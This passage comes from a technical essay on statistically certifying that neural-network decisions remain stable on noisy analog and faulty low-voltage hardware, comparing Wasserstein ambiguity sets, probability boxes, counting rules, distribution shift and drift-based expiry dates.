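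The engineer can avoid this by computing the margin on each device and putting the ball around those numbers. The margin is a single number however many weights the network has, so if its tails are not too heavy, the distance shrinks like 1/√n. This works when the network and the input are fixed before the measurements. If the engineer uses the same devices to choose between ten networks, each of the ten margins needs its own ball, with a tenth of the failure probability. If an optimizer can adjust the weights continuously, there are infinitely many possible margins, so the guarantee must again cover the weights, or the choice must be limited in some other way.

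A ball over the weights can still be useful if d is small. In the analog circuit described earlier, two process parameters caused most of the variation, and an estimate from samples converges quickly in two dimensions. The engineer then has to convert the ball over the parameters into one over the margin. If the margin never changes by more than L times the change in the parameters, a ball of radius R over the parameters maps into a ball of radius LR over the margin.

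Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) refined this step in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*. They replace the estimated distribution with a limited number of points, pass the points through the function, and compute a radius around the results that is guaranteed to cover every distribution in the original ball. By choosing the points well, they can make the additional error as small as they like. They tested the method on systems that evolve over time, including two models of cars and a ten-dimensional model of a neural network, but not on hardware errors.

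Suppose the weight errors in the eight-weight network are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.01. Near the trained weights, L is about 1.48. At ε = 1%, the largest ball over the weights for which the decision remains stable has a radius of about 0.00014, only 0.5% of the typical length of the error vector. The radius is this small because the ball includes distributions that shift the weight vectors of 1% of devices by 0.014 each in the most harmful direction and leave the other devices unchanged.

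### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that enclose the cumulative distribution of a quantity. If the quantity is the margin, the largest change probability is the height of the upper curve at zero. The DKW inequality gives a p-box from measured margins. With 1,000 devices and β = 5%, the upper curve lies 4.3 percentage points above the sampled distribution, so this box cannot certify ε = 1%, whatever the measured margins are.

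P-boxes are more interesting as descriptions of the separate noise sources, because they don't have to specify how the sources depend on one another. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) developed a method that does this for noisy inputs. They divide the range of each input into intervals and give each interval a lowest and a highest probability. They link the inputs with a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from their individual distributions. The copula also has a lower and an upper version.

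To add two inputs, the method adds every interval of one to every interval of the other and uses the copulas to bound the probability of each combination. A ReLU merges all intervals that may include values of zero or less. The resulting output bounds hold for every combination of individual distributions and dependence that fits the description.

The paper presents the mathematics without an implementation, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of terms added. A crossbar column adds 512 products, so even two intervals per product give 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) combinations. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) instead pass samples from p-boxes through ReLU networks. They prove error bounds for sufficiently dense samples and test the method on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks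 for avoiding aircraft collisions. These networks have only five inputs, which is few enough to sample densely.

Leaving the dependence between cell errors unrestricted would also weaken the guarantee for hardware, because the set would then include distributions in which every cell has the same error. In the earlier example with 10,000 equal contributions, a margin of three standard deviations under independence would shrink to 0.03 standard deviations.

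### Proving a radius

The radius in the example with 1,000 devices is too small for a proof that the ball contains the true distribution. If margins are normal with standard deviation σ, the sample distribution is on average about 1.3σ/√n from the true one, so the ball usually misses it. For 95% confidence, the radius must be at least 1.96σ/√n, because the distance between the two distributions is never smaller than the error in the sample mean. With 1,000 devices, this raises the required mean margin from 5.8σ to at least 8.8σ.

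A proof that doesn't assume a normal distribution needs some other limit on the tails. Suppose the margin always lies in an interval ten standard deviations wide. The DKW inequality then gives a valid radius of 0.043 × 10 = 0.43 standard deviations. For a decision to pass at ε = 1%, its ten smallest margins would have to average 43 standard deviations. No decision can pass, because the interval is only ten standard deviations wide.

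The 2026 paper by Figueiredo and colleagues obtains smaller radii by using the data to rule out unfavourable distributions. The method, which also requires bounded values, works as follows:

1. Divide the range of possible values into M regions and represent each region by one point.
2. Count the samples in each region and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability, with failure probability β/M.
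3. Search for the distribution within these intervals that could lie farthest from the estimate, and use an upper bound on its distance as the radius.

On a 50-dimensional dataset, the method gave a radius of 0.5 with 100 points, while an existing bound gave a radius above 11 even with the full sample of more than 100,000 points. The improvement depends on the data being concentrated in a small part of the space, and hundreds of thousands of independent weight errors are not concentrated in this way.

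Rare defects remain a problem with this method. With 1,000 samples, 100 regions and β = 5%, a region without samples may still have a probability of up to 0.83%. If the decision changes only in that region, the method's upper bound on the probability of a change is 0.83%, compared with 0.30% from counting.

### Compared with counting

For one fixed decision and independent samples from the right distribution, counting is the better method. With 1,000 devices and β = 5%, the binomial rule certifies ε = 1% if at most four devices change the decision. The running example, whose mean margin is three standard deviations, passes this test 99% of the time. The Wasserstein ball needs a mean margin of 5.8 standard deviations, even with a radius too small for a proof.

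Controlling the entire distribution of the margin with a ball is harder than controlling a single event by counting. The extra protection is worth the difficulty if the deployed devices might come from a somewhat different distribution. Hota and colleagues give a similar reason for using ambiguity sets, writing that in practice samples may be few and may not come from the true distribution.

An engineer can combine the two methods, using counting to account for sampling error and the ball to cover only the difference between the sampled and the deployed devices. With a total variation ball of radius 0.5%, the deployed devices satisfy ε = 1% if the engineer certifies a change probability of at most 0.5% for the sampled devices. This takes 598 devices without a change.

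For a Wasserstein ball of radius R around the distribution of the sampled devices, a similar rule follows from Markov's inequality. For any threshold t > 0,

P_deployed( m ≤ 0 ) ≤ P_sampled( m ≤ t ) + R/t

because a device with a margin above t has to move by at least t to change the decision. Suppose R is 0.01 standard deviations and t is 2. The last term is then 0.5%, and 598 sampled devices with margins above two standard deviations certify the deployed devices at ε = 1%. The failure probability is still 5%, and the proof needs no assumption about the tails. The engineer does have to justify R from knowledge of the hardware, since no sample from the old distribution can reveal how far the new one has moved.

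### Optimizing a design

Ambiguity sets are also useful in design problems. The optimal design tends to fit the sampled devices too closely, and the ball keeps it at a distance from the unsafe set. The scenario approach described earlier handles convex problems without a ball, but it enforces the requirement on every sample. A Wasserstein program can allow a few sampled devices to violate the requirement as long as the robust chance constraint holds.

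Suppose the system adds an adjustable digital offset to each class score, using the same offsets for every input and chip. The engineer wants to choose them so that five important inputs all keep their classes on 99% of devices. Each requirement is a linear inequality, and the hardware noise affects only the scores, not the coefficients of the offsets. Chen and colleagues show how to solve problems of this form exactly, using an optimization program with one yes-or-no variable for each sampled device. Making an ordinary chance constraint robust adds only continuous variables and linear constraints.

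The exact program can take a long time to solve. Hota and colleagues cite a proof that such problems are NP-hard even with linear constraints. A common shortcut applies CVaR to the margin itself, which makes the problem convex. This is safe but sometimes far too strict. If nine of the ten lowest margins are two standard deviations and the tenth is −50, their average is negative and the design fails, though only one device in 1,000 changes the decision. The exact test counts the bad device's distance as zero, so the ten distances still add up to 18. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut can give solutions much worse than the true optimum. Splitting ε among the separate requirements can do the same.

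With five inputs and ten classes, the ball covers 50 scores, and convergence is again slow because the dimension is high. A proven radius would usually be too large for any design to pass. Engineers can instead choose a radius by cross-validation. They try several radii, compute a design for each from part of the data, and keep the radius whose design works best on the rest.

Choosing the radius by cross-validation often leads to good designs, but the proof no longer applies because the chosen ball doesn't contain the true distribution with a known probability. Choosing the best result also favours designs that did well on the held-out devices by chance. Suppose ten radii give ten designs that each change a decision on 2% of devices, and the engineer accepts a design if it fails on at most two of 200 held-out devices. Each design has a 24% probability of passing. If the ten results were independent,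 the probability that at least one passes would be 93%. Testing all ten on the same devices makes the results similar, which usually lowers this probability, but never below 24%.

The repair is the same as for a retrained network. Once the radius and the design are final, the engineer tests the design on 299 new devices. The proof then comes from counting the test results, and the ball only helps to find the design.

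## When deployed devices differ from the measured ones

Certificates based on data assume that the measured and deployed devices are independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal methods need only the slightly weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the devices is equally probable. Real hardware can break either assumption. The measured cells may all sit on a few chips, and the deployed chips may come from a later production lot or run at a different temperature or supply voltage. Their stored values also drift after programming.

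### Many cells on few chips

Suppose an engineer measures m cells on each of n chips. As in the first section, each cell's error is the sum of a part Δ_chip, shared by the whole chip, and a part δ_cell of its own. Let s² be the total variance and ρ the share of it that comes from Δ_chip, which is also the correlation between two cells on the same chip. The shared parts average out only over the n chips, while the individual parts average out over all nm cells. The average measured error therefore has variance

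ρs²/n + (1 − ρ)s²/(nm) = (s²/nm)·[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With N independent cells the variance would be s²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

N = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Three chips with 10,000 cells each provide 30,000 measurements. If ρ, the correlation between measurements on the same chip, is zero, these provide as much information as 30,000 independent cells. That number falls to about 2,700 if ρ is 0.001, 297 if it is 0.01 and 30 if it is 0.1. Measuring more cells per chip can't raise it above the number of chips divided by ρ.

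This N applies to the average error. For the variation between chips, the sample size is close to three, because the engineer has seen only three values of Δ_chip. If Δ_chip is normally distributed, its true standard deviation could be up to 4.4 times the measured one at β = 5%. Sometimes there is only one value, as in *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025), which reports how well 100 devices on a single chip kept their values over time.

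Whole decisions also cluster by chip. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) tested a chip that sorts 8 × 8 black-and-white images of arrows into four directions. Its weights are capacitor sizes, fixed at manufacture. Each of five chips classified 4,078 images ten times. Over the ten repeats, each chip's accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.14 percentage points, but the chips' average accuracies were 0.84 to 2.18 points below the software network's. That range suggests a standard deviation between chips of roughly 0.6 points, so ρ is about 0.95. By the formula, the 50 runs give about as much information on accuracy as five independent runs would.

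For 90.3% of the images, the hardware agreed with the software network in all 50 runs. If the runs were independent, the probability of a changed decision for one such image would be at most 5.8% at β = 5%. Treating the five chips as the independent trials instead raises this limit to 45%. The results for the other images fit the earlier explanation based on small margins. Each neuron on this chip compares two voltages, and in 89% of the cases where a neuron gave the wrong output, the predicted difference between them was below 30 millivolts.

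A simulation can hide clustering if it redraws every error on each run. Yousuf and Lueker-Boden chose a simulator that keeps each chip's error pattern between runs, as a real chip does.

Production lots add another level of clustering, because chips made together share errors that other lots don't have. If an engineer tests 299 chips from one lot and none changes the decision, the certificate covers only that lot. The nested test for chips and reads also works for lots and chips, with lots in place of chips and chips in place of reads. Showing that at least 95% of lots meet ε = 1% would then take 62 lots of 299 chips each, or 14 months of production at one lot a week. Testing 299 chips from each new lot is more practical, and it certifies the lot about to ship.

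### From random bit errors to real chips

Low-voltage digital memory gives more direct evidence of what happens when a network moves to another chip. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to tolerate flipped bits in their weights. Their main network has 5.5 million 8-bit weights and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

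They also prove a bound on its error. Suppose one measures the share of wrong answers over n test images and l random patterns of bit errors. With probability at least 1 − β, the expected share of wrong answers is at most

measured error + √( ln((n + 1)/β) / n ) · (1 + √(n/l))

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the error patterns and once to the images. With 10,000 images, a million patterns and β = 1%, the bound adds 4.1 percentage points to the measured average error. At a bit error rate of 1%, one tested network had an average error of 6.73% over a million patterns, so its bound is about 10.8%. The main experiments used only 50 patterns, for which the added term would be 56 percentage points.

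The bound applies to the average error over images and chips, so it doesn't limit the probability that a particular decision changes. The proof requires the patterns of bit errors to be drawn independently from one distribution, though bits within a pattern may depend on each other. But in the patterns that Stutz and colleagues drew, each bit flipped independently, so the figure of 10.8% holds only for memories whose bits also flip independently.

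A network trained on a single fixed pattern of bit errors, with a 2.5% bit error rate, had a classification error of 7.4% on that pattern and 61.6% on random patterns with the same rate. It had learned to work around the particular faulty bits in the training pattern.

Training with new random errors at each step transferred much better. Stutz and colleagues tested such a network on fault maps measured on three real memory chips. The last column of this table gives the same network's error with independent flips, at the nearest bit error rate for which the paper reports it:

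| Chip | Bit error rate | Error with measured faults | Error with independent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% | 7.04% | 7.02% (at 1%) |
| 1 | 2.75% | 9.37% | 8.51% (at 2.5%) |
| 2 | 0.14% | 6.00% | 5.95% (at 0.1%) |
| 2 | 1.08% | 9.00% | 7.02% (at 1%) |
| 3 | about 0.5% | 12.44% | 6.50% (at 0.5%) |

Chip 1 has scattered faults, and the independent model predicts its error well. On chip 2 the faults line up along columns of the memory, so they can hit the most significant bit of many weights at once. It reached about the same classification error at a bit error rate of 1.08% as chip 1 did at 2.75%. Chip 3 also has column-aligned faults, and its error was nearly twice the prediction. (The paper lists two different sets of bit error rates for chip 3. Even at the highest, 2.3%, independent flips would give an error of only about 8.3%.)

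A better training method lowered the errors but didn't remove the difference between the chips. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that a network with separate weight limits for each layer had an error of 7.58% on chip 1 at a bit error rate of 2.75%, and 7.34% on chip 2 at 1.08%.

These measurements are more than five years old, and current memories may have other fault patterns. Even so, a noise model with exactly the right bit error rate can still predict the wrong classification error. Three chips are also too few to show how common column-aligned faults are. Stutz and colleagues defend their simple model partly because a more detailed one could overfit to a few chips.

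### Temperature, voltage and age

Even on the same chip, operating conditions can change. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on the persistent faults of chip 1 at a supply voltage where 0.39% of the bits were wrong. The network's error was 5.8% at that voltage, but rose to 67.9% at a lower voltage where 1.22% of the bits were wrong.

A network can make more errors at the higher voltage than at the lower one, even though nearly all the bits that are faulty at the higher voltage are also faulty at the lower. A network trained on the faults at the lower voltage had an error of 7.2% there and 9.5% at the higher voltage, because it had come to depend on faults that were absent at the higher voltage. Testing only at the harshest setting is therefore not always enough.

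Temperature affects analog hardware in a similar way. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) compares ways to make networks tolerate noisy computation. Adding noise during training worked best, but only when it resembled the noise during use, and changes in temperature make that hard to ensure. Klein therefore varies the noise level during training. This can make a network more stable over a range of conditions, but a certificate still needs data from those conditions.

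An engineer can test 299 devices at each of several temperatures and certify the decision only if no device changes it at any temperature. This doesn't require a smaller β for each temperature, because if the change probability exceeds 1% at some tested temperature, the probability of passing there is below 5%, and the probability of passing at every temperature can't be higher. The engineer still has to assume that the 1% bound holds between the tested temperatures.

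Ageing changes the distribution even at a constant temperature. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, programmed 3,456 memristors to conductances between 16 and 100 µS and left them. After eight days, 5.9% had drifted by 3 µS or more, and after 90 days, 9.3% had. Most of the change must have come early, because if drift had grown in proportion to time, most devices would have been past 3 µS by day 90.

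The programming method also affects drift. Renaudineau and colleagues used weak pulses that only lower the conductance. Devices programmed in a more conventional way, by raising the conductance under a current limit, drifted markedly more within hours. A drift law fitted under one programming method may therefore be wrong for the same devices under another.

### What a known shift costs

A certificate can still be used when the deployed devices differ from the measured ones, if the engineer can bound the difference. A total variation distance of δ between the two device distributions adds at most δ to the probability that a decision changes, as with the ambiguity sets described earlier.

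A smaller penalty is often possible, because δ allows for every event, while a decision changes only when the margin falls below zero. The increase in the probability of a decision change is also limited by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. If the spread of a normally distributed margin grows by 10%, the total variation distance is 4.6% and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 2.3%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to give tighter bounds for conformal prediction. In one of its examples, the older penalty approaches 2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the new bound still guarantees 90% coverage.

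Conformal methods, which can set the abstention threshold described earlier, carry a similar penalty. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each measured point i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. If the devices are independent and device i lies within total variation distance δᵢ of the deployed one, their results limit the loss of coverage to

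Σ 2wᵢδᵢ / (1 + Σwᵢ)

If all the measured devices come from one distribution, at distance δ from that of the deployed devices, the weighted bound gives nearly 2δ. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that a direct argument gives δ. The weighted bound is more useful when the measured devices come from different distributions.

Suppose an engineer measures 100 devices a month for ten months, and the distribution moves by 0.2% in total variation distance every month. With equal weights, the penalty is up to 2.2%. If the weight halves with each month of age, the penalty is up to 0.8%, but the total weight drops from 1,000 to about 200. The smallest risk level the method can support, before the penalty, therefore rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Barber and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on electricity and election data, so their performance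 on hardware is unknown.

If the ratio of the deployed distribution to the measured one is known, reweighting the data can remove the penalty entirely. For example, suppose 10% of the measured devices ran hot, but half of the deployed ones will. Each hot device then gets a weight of 5 and each cool one a weight of 0.56. Since no weight exceeds 5, the deployed change probability is at most five times the measured one. Certifying ε = 1% therefore requires showing that the measured change probability is at most 0.2%, which takes 1,497 devices without a change. Testing 299 hot devices and 299 cool ones takes fewer devices and gives a certificate that holds for any mix of the two, so reweighting makes sense mainly for data that already exist.

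A wrong ratio can also invalidate the guarantee, and a ratio over hundreds of thousands of weight errors is as unmanageable as it was for importance sampling. The ratio is easier to use when one measurable cause, such as temperature, explains the whole shift.

### Why old data cannot supply δ

Like the radius of a Wasserstein ball, δ can't be calculated from old measurements, because they would be the same whether or not next month's chips had a new defect. Changes between past lots may suggest a plausible value, but only if future changes resemble them.

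Testing a sample of new devices gives limited information about how they differ from the measured ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance between two distributions without knowing their densities. Rare defects are again the hardest to find, since a sample of 100 new chips has a 61% chance of missing a defect that affects 0.5% of chips. With 299 new chips, the engineer can ignore the old data and certify the decision at ε = 1% by counting failures.

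The remaining option is to use knowledge of the hardware. A manufacturer might know that a process change affects at most one chip in 200, or might control the temperature so tightly that the noise can hardly change. The certificate is then conditional on these assumptions about the hardware.

### Testing the chip that will be used

The most direct remedy, which Yan, Hu and Shi suggest, is an acceptance test on every chip after programming. The engineer runs each important input on the chip and compares the answer with the noise-free network's stored answer. If the errors are frozen, one run per input shows whether the answers match under the test conditions. The chip's production lot and the correlation between its cells no longer matter, because the tested device is the one deployed.

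If the chip also has read noise, the test must be repeated, and 299 runs without a change certify ε = 1% for that chip and input. These runs must be independent, but slow fluctuations make reads taken in quick succession correlated. If all 299 runs came from one burst and every pair of reads had a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about ten independent runs under the formula for clustered samples. Spreading the runs over hours or days reduces the correlation.

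The memory chips that Stutz and colleagues studied also had intermittent faults. On chip 2, at an error rate of about 1%, bits that failed on every access accounted for only a tenth of the errors, so a single acceptance run would miss many of the rest.

An acceptance test says nothing about later changes, so the engineer has to repeat it. A sequential test can raise an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without a fixed number of runs. Suppose a change probability of 0.1% is acceptable and 1% is not. The test starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every run:

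- If the answer changes, multiply the score by 10, the ratio of 1% to 0.1%.
- If it doesn't, multiply the score by 0.991, the ratio of 99% to 99.9%.

If the runs are independent and the true change probability stays at or below 0.1%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The engineer can therefore check the score after every run and stop the chip when it reaches 20. Two changed answers within the first 180 runs are enough to reach 20. If the change probability is 1% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after a few hundred runs.

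A long period of good results pushes the score far below 1, which delays a later alarm. The engineer can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 at each retest, but the 5% then applies to each retest separately. Other sequential tests check whether new data are exchangeable with old data, without modelling either distribution. Barber and colleagues mention Vovk's work on these tests and their use in detecting distribution changes.

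The 5% limit applies to false alarms. It doesn't bound the probability that the test misses a chip that has become worse, so the absence of an alarm doesn't certify the chip. To renew the certificate, the engineer needs a fixed number of new runs in which the decision doesn't change. For 12 monthly renewals, 546 runs each time would keep the probability of any false renewal below 5%. A renewal restores the guarantee for the chip's condition at that moment. If the chip fails the test, reprogramming removes the accumulated drift but creates new programming errors, so the acceptance test has to start over.

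### An expiry date

Between two tests, whether the certificate still holds depends on how quickly the chip can change. A drift law can give the certificate an expiry date. If every cell lost the same percentage, the eight-weight network's decision would stay the same, because both class scores would shrink by the same factor. The decision can change when cells drift by different amounts. Under the power law for phase-change memory, these differences grow roughly with the logarithm of time, as does the spread in IBM's ReRAM model.

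Suppose the margin has mean μ and, just after programming, standard deviation s₀. If drift adds an independent normal error with standard deviation b·s₀·ln t, where t is the number of seconds since programming, the mean margin in standard deviations is

μ / ( s₀·√(1 + (b·ln t)²) )

At ε = 1%, the certificate expires when this ratio falls to 2.33. If μ = 3s₀, as in the running example, and drift contributes a standard deviation of s₀/2 after one day (b = 0.044), the certificate lasts about three and a half years.

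That date is very sensitive to errors in b, because the time limit depends exponentially on 1/b. If b is 10% larger, the certificate expires in less than eight months. The engineer should calculate the date from an upper confidence limit on b and include in β the chance that this limit is too low. The limit has to account for differences between chips, so it needs drift data from many chips, not just many cells. Even then, measurements over 90 days can't show whether the logarithmic law still holds after three years.

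It is safer to set the expiry no later than the age of the oldest devices tested. The engineer can program 299 chips, store them for 90 days under the intended conditions and test them. If none changes the decision, the certificate covers 90-day-old chips without relying on a drift law. Covering younger chips requires tests at earlier ages or evidence that the decision only becomes less stable with time.
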